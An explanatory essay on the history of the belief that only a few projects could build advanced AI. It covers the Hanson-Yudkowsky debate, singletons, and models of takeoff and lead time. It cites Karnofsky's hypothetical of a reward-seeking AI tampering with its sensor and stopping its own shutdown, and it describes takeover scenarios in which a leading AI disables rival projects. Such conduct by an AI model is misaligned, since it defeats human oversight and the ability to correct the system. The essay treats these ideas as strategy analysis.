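# Origins of the assumption that only a few projects could build advanced AI

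## What was assumed, by whom and when

From about 2000 to the early 2020s, most people who wrote about how to make advanced artificial intelligence go well expected that only one organisation, or a handful, would be able to build it. They also tended to think outsiders could identify and influence those organisations. This general expectation, the few-projects assumption, affected where donors sent their money, which situations researchers studied, and what OpenAI promised the public in its 2018 Charter. Hardly anyone defended it at length, so its origins are hard to trace.

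### Basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) uses a looser definition, human performance or better "across a wide range of cognitive tasks". Grant-makers and governance researchers often preferred the term transformative AI, which is defined by the AI's effects. Holden Karnofsky (2016) defined it in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* as AI that sets off a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Dafoe (2018), in *AI Governance*, required only radical changes in welfare, wealth or power. A system might meet Dafoe's definition without being general, so "few will build transformative AI" and "few will build AGI" are separate predictions.

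Developers train a modern AI system by feeding examples through a network of simple processing units arranged in layers. When the output is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections between the units. After enough examples, the network has learned patterns that nobody programmed into it, and the trained network is called a model. Training takes an enormous amount of calculation, or compute, on specialised chips. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, including data, specialised staff and compute.

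Here, "project" means an organisation, or several working together, that is trying to build AGI and can decide what happens to it. "The frontier" means the most capable systems at a given time and the projects that build them.

Alignment is the work of getting an AI to do what its makers intend. Karnofsky's example of how it might fail is a system that learns by collecting reward, like DeepMind's Atari-playing program, whose reward was the game score. A far more capable system, acting outside a video game, could find that the surest way to get a high reward is to tamper with the sensor that reports it and stop anyone from switching the system off. The number of projects matters because each additional one is another group of people who have to get alignment right.

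### Who was writing about AI strategy

The Singularity Institute, which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000 and which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), was the first organisation to work on the problem full time. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010) summed up its position a decade later in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They suspected that AI was mainly a software problem and would need new insight. By the time someone had that insight, there might be enough spare hardware to run many fast copies of the program. The first AI with humanlike ability at AI research might then improve itself far beyond human level before researchers or policymakers had developed adequate safety measures. They doubted that anyone could enforce a restrictive global treaty, given what AI had to offer. They proposed promoting "Friendly AI",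 a system whose benevolent motives would persist as it rewrote itself.

They put great weight on coming first, arguing that the first self-improving AIs might shape later civilisation much as the first self-copying molecule, though crude, shaped life. They did not say how many teams would get that far, but they evidently had more than one in mind, because they worried about an arms race that the competitor most willing to skimp on safety might win. They discussed compute only as something the world may have too much of. The assumption that only a few projects could build advanced AI is older than today's high training costs.

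By 2012, a single careful team featured regularly in the discussion. *AI Risk and Opportunity*, a post on the forum LessWrong that year, collected strategic questions that people in this circle wanted answered. They included how to be sure a Friendly AI team would be altruistic, how much it must spend on security, whether it could work on a seastead (a floating settlement), and how hard it would be to stabilise the world so that the work could go slowly. These questions make most sense if one team's choices determine the outcome. Others on the list, about arms races and dealing with governments and corporations, do not depend on that assumption.

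The philosopher Nick Bostrom led a second group, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) supplied much of the field's vocabulary, including "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The two groups overlapped but did not agree on everything. One commenter on *AI Risk and Opportunity*, who knew both, recalled that people at the Oxford institute gave each step in the sequence (AI this century, then a runaway takeoff, then disaster) a probability between 20% and 80%, and the whole sequence about 10–20%. By that account, they thought a sudden takeoff quite likely but were much less sure of it than the Singularity Institute was.

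Demis Hassabis and his co-founders started DeepMind in 2010. In a talk that McDowell (2026) reports, Hassabis recalled that the business plan had two steps, to solve intelligence and then to use it to solve everything else. Sebastian Mallaby writes in *The Infinity Machine*, his history of the company, that Hassabis "shared the assumption" that a singleton offered the best chance of safe AI. In passages that a *Book review* on LessWrong quotes, Mallaby describes him imagining a band of elite scientists in a secluded research centre, part Manhattan Project and part science-fiction space station. Google bought DeepMind in 2014. OpenAI's founding as a non-profit in 2015 ended the hope of gathering the best people into one team.

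Karnofsky announced in 2016 that Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker he ran (now called Coefficient Giving), would make AI risk a major priority. He put at least a 10% chance on transformative AI within twenty years. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended $30 million over three years for OpenAI, and Karnofsky took a seat on its board. The same year, it recommended an eighth as much for MIRI, $3.75 million over three years. The Future of Humanity Institute got just under $2 million, according to Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — General Support* (2017). Open Philanthropy recommended more for OpenAI partly because it thought that, if transformative AI came early, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over events than groups that worked only on reducing risk.

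Governance researchers were the last to organise. Allan Dafoe's group, the Centre for the Governance of AI, grew out of Bostrom's institute. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*, he said the group had almost a dozen people. Its 2018 research agenda set many of the questions that the field later studied.

The companies now at the frontier come partly from this same history. Schuett and colleagues name OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic as companies with the stated goal of building AGI. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021, and Google DeepMind is a merger of two leading laboratories, DeepMind and Google Brain. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reported that in August 2026 Google's leaders signalled that AGI was within reach, while Hassabis handed over day-to-day control of Google DeepMind to concentrate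 on AGI's future. In the same shake-up, Google's chief scientist Jeff Dean and several top researchers left to found a competing startup that aims to automate machine-learning research. Keep The Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?* still places AGI in the hands of "a handful of massive private companies".

### The problem of evidence

Few people argued for the assumption, so the evidence that people held it has to come from other things they wrote: plans that make sense only if the assumption is true, models of a race among a fixed number of teams, and private letters that later became public. It is easy to read too much into any of these.

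In making its grant to OpenAI, Open Philanthropy wanted to get close to any of the "small number of existing organizations" in industry that were explicitly working toward transformative AI, were advancing the state of the art, and employed top research talent. It thought OpenAI and DeepMind fitted best. A third company, Vicarious, might have qualified but published too little for anyone to tell. This describes the industry in 2017 and doesn't show that Open Philanthropy thought nobody would catch up with the leaders. In the same write-up, it said that predicting or planning ten or more years ahead is very hard, and its questions for later review included whether OpenAI still seemed to be one of the few leading groups. The grant does show that Open Philanthropy believed the projects worth influencing were already visible, and that a board seat was a way to influence one.

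Dafoe's agenda also needs careful reading. It opens with a scenario in which "a leading AI lab" concludes that, with a big push, it could reach superhuman capabilities in strategic domains within 6 to 24 months. Later Dafoe asks how a leading team might keep its lead, whether closing off its research would help, and whether races become more dangerous as the leader's margin shrinks. The scenario and the questions all involve a leader, but Dafoe calls the scenario hypothetical and leaves open whether safety will require centralised control over AI development or whether a cooperating world with several powers could manage it. His questions are decent evidence of where attention went, but much weaker evidence of what he expected. *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, a talk by Dewey (2017), the Open Philanthropy officer in charge of the subject, has the same slant. Dewey divides the problem in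 two, and the strategic half concerns how "influential actors" will react to advanced AI.

Mallaby's account of Hassabis has a different weakness. It is a historian's description, published in 2026, of what Hassabis believed more than a decade earlier. By 2026, the race that followed had made the idea of a single team look more attractive, so documents from the time deserve more weight.

These sources are not independent of one another. Dafoe (2018), in *GovAI Annual Report 2018*, thanks Bostrom's institute as host and Open Philanthropy as one of the funders. His research agenda acknowledges Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Karnofsky and Dario Amodei, who was then at OpenAI and later headed Anthropic. Open Philanthropy disclosed, unprompted, that Amodei and another OpenAI researcher, Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister.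 None of this is sinister, and Karnofsky had himself listed the danger of an "echo chamber" among his reservations. Still, half a dozen texts from this circle that all picture a small number of developers are closer to one observation than to six.

Outside the circle, *The whole brain architecture approach* (2021) reported that at least 72 projects were working on AGI at the end of 2020, 15 of them new since 2017. That would make the assumption false if it had been about who was trying, but it was always about who could succeed, which can't be determined by counting projects.

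### An early doubt

One of the few early texts to notice the assumption is a post of less than a page. Bergal (2020), in *AGI in a vulnerable world*, which the research group AI Impacts published on 25 March 2020, describes a world where a very large number of people can build unsafe AGI before anyone can build a safe one. (AI Impacts also had support from the same funder, though Open Philanthropy's *AI Impacts — General Support (2016)* (2017) puts that grant at only $32,000.)

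Bergal writes that for such a world to be likely, safe AGI would have to be considerably harder to build than unsafe AGI. Either progress would have to depend more on software than on compute, or the compute available to individuals would have to grow quickly and unsafe AGI would have to be a fairly direct extension of existing methods. Organisations would also have to be bad at keeping software secret, either because their security was poor or because someone was willing to extort the information from researchers. She adds a variant in which a safe AGI comes first but cannot protect the world against the unsafe ones that follow.

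Her reasons came from the state of machine learning in 2020. Large organisations made most of the progress at the frontier, but smaller teams were close behind and could reproduce impressive results with far fewer resources. She doubted that the large organisations could protect their software from a determined and well-funded thief. Norms of openness spread knowledge quickly, and an organisation that abandoned them would find it harder to recruit. She had the impression that writers on AI risk had paid more attention to bad incentives among "a small number of actors", such as arms races. She offered this as an intuition and asked for feedback. She also thought that AGI was much more likely to end in catastrophe if more than a small number of well-resourced actors could build it. She shared the preference for few builders but doubted the forecast that there would be few, a distinction that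 most of the literature had not made.

Some replies to Bergal's post explained why people expected few builders. One reader argued that a world where many can build AGI must first pass through a stage where a couple of people can. Somebody would probably build it at that stage, and things would then get much better or much worse very quickly. This argument assumes that takeoff is rapid and that the first people able to build AGI go ahead. Another reader questioned the second assumption. If regulation or a frightening accident made each capable actor only 1% likely to build an unaligned AGI, then on average about a hundred actors would be capable before one did. The first reader was unconvinced, because one of the two people he had met who considered building AGI an important goal had said he was "prepared to walk over bodies" to do it.

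Another reply disputed the assumption of a rapid takeoff. Its author expected gradual progress and pictured one giant system that costs $10 billion to deploy, a hundred slightly worse ones at $100 million each, and a million still worse ones at $10,000 each. Each tier costs $10 billion in total, so the lesser systems together would outweigh the best one, and being first would be worth much less. The author also acknowledged that if running a finished system is cheap compared with developing it, there will be many copies of the best one, and who controls them will matter a lot.

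Others doubted Bergal's evidence that small teams could keep up. One reader thought compute for ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, had been too cheap for anyone to bother economising, so later savings by small teams proved little about the expensive systems to come. Another thought it didn't matter who found the savings, as long as something barely possible with massive compute soon became possible with much less.

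People came to expect that only a few projects could build advanced AI for several reasons. The oldest argument is that fast self-improvement would produce a single winner, as the Singularity Institute argued. Another is that if only a few researchers are good enough to build AGI, they may all end up in a few places. A third is the cost of computing, which became a stronger argument as training bills rose. Some people also believed that fewer developers would be safer, but that is a reason to want few projects, not evidence that there will be few. The expectation later became part of plans for a "pivotal act", in which the first AGI would remove the danger from later ones, then of OpenAI's Charter, and of company and government strategies that relied on it to very different degrees. How much any of these arguments can support depends on what "few" means, and people have used the word for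 at least five different claims.

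## Five different claims under one name

Someone who said in 2015 that only a few projects would be able to build AGI could have meant any of five things. These claims depend on different facts, and evidence for one often doesn't support another.

| Version | Claim | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Single leader | One project will be far enough ahead to decide what happens next | The lead, meaning the time by which one project is ahead of the next |
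| Few at first | Only a handful of projects can reach a new level of capability when it first becomes possible | The number of projects with the money and skill to be early |
| Lasting barrier | Everyone else stays unable to reach that level for many years | How the entry cost (what a newcomer must spend to match a given system) changes over time |
| Controllable set | Outsiders can identify the capable projects and persuade, regulate or stop them | How visible the inputs are, such as chips and staff, and who has authority over the projects |
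| Fewer is better | The number of projects ought to be small, whatever it would otherwise be | The risk that each project adds |

Fewer-is-better is a judgement of value and the other four are forecasts.

### One winner or several

Most of the vocabulary in this area concerns the single-leader version. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom asked whether there would be one superintelligent power or many, and writers have since argued about "unipolar" and "multipolar" outcomes. *Multipolar Scenarios*, an Alignment Forum glossary entry by Raemon and Dakara, defines a multipolar scenario as one where no single AI or agent takes over the world. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) makes much the same distinction between one AGI that controls everything and a more or less stable balance among several.

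All of these terms describe the outcome, not how many projects could build the technology. Bostrom was careful to distinguish the two when he wrote about takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far above it. He thought the number of projects that go through takeoff together mattered less than the number that come out so closely matched that none has a decisive strategic advantage, his term for a lead big enough for complete world domination.

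How far ahead is far enough? The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tried to answer this in a draft on what they call the polarity problem: how likely a single winner is, given that at least one power-seeking AGI exists. They imagine that the first such AI will try to disable its rivals and that the second will try to protect itself. Call the length of takeoff T, the time needed to prepare an attack A, the time needed to prepare a defence D, and the second AI's lag L. The first AI can attack at time T + A. The second has its defence ready at L + T + D. So there is one winner if T + A is less than L + T + D, and since T appears on both sides, the condition is just

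A < L + D.

The length of takeoff doesn't affect the model's result, which is odd because a fast takeoff is the usual reason for expecting one winner. This happens because the model assumes that every AI's takeoff is equally long and that the other three times don't depend on that length, though they probably do. Shulman (2011), writing for the Singularity Institute about military uses of AI, pointed out that rivals a few months behind might be many technological generations behind if progress is fast enough. In the model, that would make A shorter or D longer.

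The answer depends heavily on the inputs. On Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's illustrative figures, the chance of a single winner is 92% or more if the lag is expected to last months and attacks and defences are expected to take days. It is about 0.3% if the lag averages 15 units of time, an attack 30 and a defence 3. They argue tentatively for the high end, using cybersecurity as their example. If an attacker and a defender each have the resources to find one flaw in a system, they will probably find different flaws, and the attacker gets in. But as Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge, the advantage may pass to the defender once it can find nearly all the flaws, and a superintelligent defender might well be able to.

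More projects make a single leader less likely, because the lag behind the leader is usually shorter and the leader has more rivals to beat. But the number of projects doesn't determine whether there is one. Fifty laboratories could all trail the front one by two years, which would leave a single leader. If three laboratories reached AGI in the same week, there would be no single leader, even though this case fully fits the few-at-first version.

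Another way to draw the distinction is to ask whether capability grows inside one project or across the whole economy. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, observed that until an AI is doing most of the work of improving itself, most of its improvement comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving about as fast. In the same discussion, Paul Christiano noted that a team with a billion-dollar budget that became 10,000 times more productive would still produce only a modest fraction of the world's output. He agreed with Bostrom that a very fast change could give one project a decisive advantage, especially if it took everyone by surprise. Without such a change, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

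It is also easy to lose track of whether the single leader is a country or a laboratory within it, and the first laboratory to succeed can still lack the power to decide what happens next. A participant in that discussion gave the United States in 1945, with its few atom bombs, as an example of decisive strategic advantage. Grace replied that this was plausible for a country that made up a large part of the world, but that any small group inside the bomb project would have struggled to gain the same advantage.

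### Few at first, and for how long

In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) make the clearest case that only a few projects can build advanced AI at first, but that no lasting barrier keeps others out. A dollar of training compute buys more performance each year because chips get cheaper and better algorithms need less calculation. More people can therefore afford any given level of performance, which they call the access effect. The biggest spenders also get more performance from the same budget, which they call the performance effect.

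The paper's example is a "Capability X" that nobody can build at first. The largest investor builds it first, then a company with a moderate budget, and finally an individual. By that time the largest investor has something much better. If this is right, the few-at-first version could be true of every new capability even if the lasting-barrier version is always false.

Pilz and colleagues list several things that would change the timing. If leaders raise their spending faster than others, or keep their algorithmic advances secret, followers fall further behind. If a task has a performance ceiling, smaller projects catch up because further improvement is worth little. Computers have read handwritten digits almost perfectly since the early 2000s, for example. If a leader publishes a model's parameters (the connection strengths it learned in training), anyone with the hardware to run the model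 can use it without paying for the training.

The lasting-barrier version usually appears with the single-leader version. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, by Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, describes a "dominance doctrine", which they attribute to a range of experts and do not endorse. According to this doctrine, once AI systems do AI research, any gap between the leader and the rest can only grow, so even a small lead becomes impossible to close.

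That reasoning is missing a step. Suppose two projects follow exactly the same accelerating curve, one of them three months behind. The difference in capability between them widens every day, but the follower still reaches each level three months after the leader. The widening gap is therefore a reason to expect a single leader, which may be able to do a great deal in those three months, but it doesn't show that the follower will never reach the same level. The leader would have to prevent that, and in the doctrine it does so by using its advantage to shut down all other AI programmes, by threat or by force.

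Bostrom (2005) had made the same connection in *What is a Singleton?*, writing that an agency with a decisive lead could use its technology to prevent others from catching up. So a single leader may create a lasting barrier if it chooses to, but high costs or a law could also create one without a leader. A lasting barrier also doesn't imply that only a few projects entered the field before it arose. For example, fifty projects might already have the chips they need when governments ban further sales.

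### Few, but not necessarily within reach

Suppose that only four projects can build AGI, but one is a secret military programme and another is in a country whose government ignores foreign regulators. Outsiders could then influence only two of the four.

Still, the controllable-set version is what makes the small number useful to anyone who wants to change the outcome. In a 2020 essay, Dafoe compared three views of advanced AI. In one, "one or several" superintelligent agents are far above everything else. In another, there is a worldwide ecology of many AI systems, some of them more like services or corporations than like agents. In the third, AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity. Dafoe wrote that if the superintelligent-agent view is right, the priority is to find the groups most likely to build superintelligence and help them get the culture, expertise and infrastructure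 to do it well. That advice works only if someone can identify those groups and they will listen. In the other two views, the risk and the chances to reduce it are spread over many more people and institutions. Dafoe thought all three views had value and wanted a broad portfolio of work.

Pilz and colleagues make more limited use of the controllable-set version. They argue that governments should oversee large compute investors because these investors will probably develop dangerous capabilities first, and that this oversight addresses the most severe risks "at least for a time". That qualification follows from their model, in which a falling entry cost spreads the dangerous capability to people who are not large investors and whom nobody is overseeing.

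A project's visibility depends on what it has to buy. A data centre full of specialised chips is hard to hide. Bostrom published his book when AI research needed little more than a personal computer. He saw monitoring as a harder problem and suggested that an ordinary software project could serve as a front. He thought the capable people would be easier to find than the projects, because they publish papers, attend conferences and know one another.

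A controllable set of projects doesn't have to be small, either. Aviation regulators oversee hundreds of airlines. If every AGI project had to buy its chips from the same two or three suppliers, governments might be able to track many projects through the suppliers' order books.

### A preference about the number

The simplest argument for having fewer projects is that each additional one raises the total risk of catastrophe. If each project has an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is 5% with one project, about 19% with four and about 64% with twenty.

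Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein start from similar premises and reach the opposite conclusion. In their example, each new AGI has a 10% chance of sharing humanity's values. If one AGI defeats all the others, humanity has a 10% chance of a good outcome. If a large number survive, about a tenth of them will be on humanity's side, and people may be able to keep some influence through alliances, as small states do. They tentatively judge the case with many survivors safer, though they accept that people could become casualties of long wars between AIs. The two calculations differ on whether a single bad AI is enough to ruin everything, in which case allies would not help much.

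The risk per project may also depend on how close the projects are to one another. Bostrom warns in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) that publishing code and research could make the race so close that no project can adopt a safety method that slows it down without falling behind. But openness also makes it less likely that a small group will monopolise the benefits. On this account, three closely matched projects could be more dangerous than twenty with one well ahead, so the number of projects alone would not show how large the risk is.

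Some arguments for fewer projects also draw on the forecasts. *Superintelligence 28*, another instalment of the reading group, summarises Bostrom's case for collaboration: if several projects are close to AI and the first will gain a great deal, all of them may sacrifice safety to win. Replying on the same page, the policy researcher Miles Brundage objected that many of Bostrom's proposals depend on progress being easy once AI gets close to human level. He thought a highly secretive international project makes less sense if that progress is slow and difficult.

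A preference for fewer projects is only useful if someone can change the number. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), from the research organisation Forethought, disputes the claim that the Western projects will merge anyway, which people sometimes use to defend merging them. It argues that rising costs push towards fewer projects but not necessarily to one. If the revenue from AGI is more than twice the cost of training it, two projects can split the revenue and both profit, and antitrust law works against a monopoly. Forethought's best guess, held with very little confidence, is that a merger would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. Even if the Western projects merged, China would still have its own.

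### A worked example

In an invented case, there are four projects, and the leader is three months ahead of the next. The first AGI costs $1 billion to build, and the cost of matching it falls tenfold every two years. (This is about the rate in one example from Pilz and colleagues, in which the company Mosaic claimed to match GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI language model, for a tenth of the price two years later.) After t years, matching the first AGI costs $1 billion × 10^(−t/2). A newcomer has $10 million.

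| | Year 0 | Year 2 | Year 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of matching the first AGI | $1 billion | $100 million | $1 million |
| What the newcomer can pay | 1% of the cost | 10% of the cost | Ten times the cost |
| Single leader | True only if three months is long enough to act decisively | False for this system, if rivals are still free to build | The same as in year 2 |
| Few at first | True | Still true of year 0, and perhaps true again of newer systems | The same as in year 2 |
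| Lasting barrier | Seems true to the newcomer | Still seems true to the newcomer | False |
| Controllable set | True if all four projects are visible and within reach | Doubtful, since many companies have $100 million | Almost certainly false |
| Fewer is better | Open to argument, and governments could act on it | Harder to act on | Very hard to act on without controlling chips or software |

The newcomer can afford the system in year 4, and a newcomer with ten times the money can afford it two years sooner. If the cost fell tenfold every ten years instead, the newcomer with $10 million would have to wait twenty years, and most people would call that a lasting barrier. The year 0 column would be the same in both cases, so an observer who knows only that the first system cost $1 billion and that four projects could pay for it can't tell which rate applies.

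By year 6, the newcomer can match the best system of year 0 but not the best current one. Suppose the same savings apply to systems of every size and are available to everyone. The newcomer's $10 million then buys what $10 billion would have bought in year 0, while a leader that still spends $1 billion gets what would have cost $1 trillion. The leader therefore keeps a hundredfold advantage in effective spending. Whether that protects anyone depends on whether the danger comes from having the best system or from having one that is good enough to do harm. If the year 0 system could already design a pandemic virus, the leaders' better systems offer little protection unless the leaders can use them for defence.

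The effect of the three-month lead depends on how long attack and defence take. Under Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's condition, a 90-day lag produces a single winner if an attack takes 30 days to prepare. If an attack takes 150 days and a defence takes 30, the second project is safe after 120 days and the attack comes too late. The condition doesn't depend on the newcomer's budget. But if the leader wins in year 0 and stops everyone else, the newcomer's money will still be useless in year 4, however cheap the system has become.

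### Where the versions run together

Some authors have kept these questions apart. CFG, a European think tank, places its five scenarios for advanced AI on two axes, the speed of progress and the concentration of development, so its framework allows for fast progress among many developers. Bess (2020), in *Plan B for strong AI*, arranges the experts' disagreements as nested questions. He asks first whether takeoff will be hard or soft and then, only if it is soft, whether a "global hegemon" will emerge, presumably because he thinks a hard takeoff would settle the matter.

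Others switch between versions of the claim. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* treats "centralized" and "unipolar" as the same thing and gives two examples: governments nationalising AI laboratories or working closely with them, and a single AGI escaping everyone's control. The first example is about who builds AI, and the second is about who ends up in charge. A nationalised American project could face an equally capable Chinese one, which would make development centralised and the outcome multipolar. Development could also be spread across a hundred laboratories and still end with one escaped AGI in control.

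"Singleton" has had a similar history. Bostrom's examples in 2005 included a democratic world republic, a dictatorship and a superintelligent machine, and he allowed that a singleton might form because everyone came to share the same values or self-enforcing moral code. He thought it more likely than not that a singleton would eventually form. That could happen even with hundreds of AGI projects, if they or their governments later came to an agreement. But Mallaby, writing about Hassabis, seems to use the word for a single research team. A reader who understands it that way could mistake Bostrom's forecast about the eventual political order for one about how many laboratories will be able to build AGI.

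## Fast self-improvement and the single winner

The argument for a single winner begins with the British statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good wrote that human survival depended on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine, which he defined as one that could far surpass every intellectual activity of even the cleverest person. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could do the same in turn, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave people far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention anyone needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Vernor Vinge's essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* quotes this passage and includes the condition.

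Good thought this would probably happen before 2000. The contest in his argument is between the machine and mankind, and it leaves open who else might be building one. To get from his explosion to one winning project takes several more steps:

1. An AI becomes good enough at AI research that each improvement helps it make the next.
2. Most of the gains stay inside the project that owns it.
3. The project's advantage over its rivals grows until it is decisive.
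4. The project, or its AI, uses the advantage to stop everyone else, so the lead outlasts the takeoff.

The argument supports the single-leader version of the few-projects assumption. It supports the lasting-barrier version only if the leader chooses to enforce a barrier. It doesn't support the few-at-first version, because it doesn't limit the number of projects at the start. If the explosion needs only a clever idea and an ordinary computer, almost anyone might be first.

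### Why a single winner might be welcome

These steps end in what Bostrom called a singleton. In his 2005 note on the idea, he said a singleton could prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the main features of its territory, such as taxation. He thought history was moving toward one, from hunter-gatherer bands through chiefdoms and city-states to nations and international bodies. Better surveillance and lie detection might help a singleton form, while cryptography might hinder it. It could arise from a breakthrough in AI, or from political agreement after a catastrophe, since the League of Nations and the United Nations both followed world wars.

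He also saw reasons to want a singleton. It could prevent arms races, a wasteful scramble for resources in space, and evolutionary pressures that lead to terrible outcomes that no one chose. A singleton that already existed could also stop a state, an elite or an individual from using a decisive technological lead to harm everyone else or take most of the world's resources. This benefit is hard to square with the idea of a race to be first, because here the singleton protects against whoever wins the race.

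The main danger is that a singleton could govern badly. People can leave a badly run country, and its neighbours can overtake it or show it a better way, but a singleton has no neighbours. Bostrom thought a singleton might also be permanent, because the technology that keeps order could prevent any challenge from within.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky on locality

In late 2008 Yudkowsky argued about this with Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, in a long exchange of blog posts. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts ("foom" is slang for runaway self-improvement). Both expected machine intelligence to transform the economy, although Hanson thought software copies of human brains would probably come before AI. They disagreed about whether one small team's system could outgrow the rest of the world or whether its gains would spread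 through trade and copying.

Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, whose tools can be used to improve one another. It keeps its improvements to itself until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. He asked what it would take to convince an investor that this had even a tiny chance of working. The closest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who understood in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed a thousand professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, but by the early 1970s he had lost most of his funding and the team had dispersed. Hanson thought the team had enough key insights, but its tools also needed thousands of small improvements, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

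Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's loop was too weak. He thought a competitor's advantage depended on how quickly its output fed back into its own improvement, and a computer mouse does not make its inventor much cleverer. An AI that rewrites itself would have a far tighter loop. His best argument for locality, though, was that AIs would find it hard to share improvements. If two AIs with different designs each learn what an apple is, their thoughts about it are in effect written in different languages. An AI could therefore change its own code much more easily than it could sell the change to an AI built on other principles. In 2008 hardly any AI program imported knowledge that another program had learned, so he expected improvements, and the further improvements they made possible, to stay where they were made. People would gain least, since biological brains cannot be upgraded this way.

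He also doubted that the world would fill with specialised AIs that traded with one another. Human skill at biology research, for example, draws on many parts of the mind, and he thought a machine that could do that job could learn many others too. He found the idea of an economy of narrow but human-level AIs as odd as that of an economy that could manufacture only toasters.

Hanson replied that visionaries typically produce incompatible designs in the early stage of a technology. As the technology matures, people settle on shared standards, and those who start from scratch rarely beat groups that pool their improvements. He argued that a capable AI would also need an enormous amount of content, most of it inherited from human culture, and he called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from raw data and the right mathematical design. He was equally sceptical about speed. He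 estimated that a program would need more than sixty doublings in capability to go from unimportant to able to take over the world, and he understood Yudkowsky to expect this within about a week. Yudkowsky said this was wrong and that he pictured some years of work to reach a critical point, then an improvement of between a hundredfold and a millionfold before the AI had advanced nanotechnology. A takeoff of two years would be fast enough for his argument. Hanson answered that the world might then notice after one year and have another year to destroy the AI. Yudkowsky thought that keeping a project secure for two years would be difficult but not unheard of.

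Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed on more than the tone of their debate suggests. Hanson had listed factors that widen the best competitor's lead, such as unequal resources and designs that depend on a few crucial choices, and factors that limit it, such as leaks and shared standards. Yudkowsky accepted the whole list and added to it. How strong each factor will be in AI remains an empirical question.

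AI since 2008 has borne out parts of both positions. Today's leading models learn from a large share of everything people have written, which fits Hanson's view that content matters. Most of them also use variants of one design, the transformer, so companies can often adopt improvements that others publish. But one model can write software, summarise case law and answer questions about biology, which is much closer to Yudkowsky's general learner than to a market of specialists. Neither man was right about data. Yudkowsky expected a well-designed mind to need little of it, and Hanson dismissed a recipe that now looks fairly close to how companies train these models.

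Hanson also worried that believing a technology would produce a single winner could make that outcome more likely, because if enough people expected it, they would stop sharing and start racing. Yudkowsky thought this was true only of a middle range of technologies, where sharing keeps everyone level and secrecy lets one project pull ahead. He expected that somebody working on AI would eventually make a discovery big enough to take over the world, however openly everyone had shared until then.

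### Comparing the lead with the takeoff

Six years later, Bostrom's *Superintelligence* gave the dispute some notation. The rate at which a system improves equals the effort going into improving it (optimisation power, O) divided by how hard it is to improve (recalcitrance, R):

dI/dt = O / R.

The effort to improve an AI system comes from the project's staff, from outside work the project can use, and from the system itself. Bostrom uses the term "crossover" for the point at which the system contributes more than the other two sources combined. Hanson in effect argues that no single system will reach the crossover while the rest of the world makes no progress.

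In one of Bostrom's examples, people supply a constant effort c, and the system becomes easier to improve in proportion to its capability I, so the difficulty of improving it is R = 1/I. Before the system helps, dI/dt = cI, and he picks c so that capability doubles every 18 months. When the system adds its own effort, the equation becomes dI/dt = (c + I)I. Starting from the crossover, where the system's effort equals people's (I = c), the next doubling takes 7.5 months instead of 18. Capability has grown a thousandfold just before month 18, when the formula goes to infinity. Bostrom offers this only as an illustration, and growth would hit physical limits at some point.

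Suppose a second project follows the same curve six months behind. When the leader reaches the crossover, it is only 26% more capable than the follower. By the time the leader has grown a thousandfold from that point, the follower is at less than four times the crossover level, and the leader is about 260 times as capable as the follower. Even with a lag of one month, the leader would be 40 times as capable.

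Most of chapter 5 relies on a simpler comparison between the length of the takeoff and the length of the lead. If the takeoff is shorter, the first project finishes before the second one starts, but if it is much longer, several projects go through it together. The table applies this to a six-month lead, assuming that a takeoff multiplies capability by a thousand at a steady percentage rate.

| Length of takeoff | Where the second project is when the first finishes | How much more capable the first project is |
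|---|---|---|
| One week | Still almost six months from starting | 1,000 times |
| One year | Halfway through | About 32 times |
| Twenty years | Six months from the end | About 1.2 times |

The thousandfold figure is invented, but the twenty-year result hardly depends on it. Even if the takeoff multiplied capability by a million, the leader would finish only about 1.4 times as capable as the follower.

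Assuming steady growth favors the follower, however. In Bostrom's version of the one-year case, the crossover comes after nine months and strong superintelligence three months later. The leader finishes in month 12, and the second project, which started in month 6, doesn't reach its crossover until month 15. Bostrom thinks the leader could use those three months to disable its rival. The same could happen in a twenty-year takeoff if nearly all the growth came in the last three months. The leader's advantage therefore depends more on how its lead compares with the length of the fastest period of growth than on how long the whole takeoff lasts.

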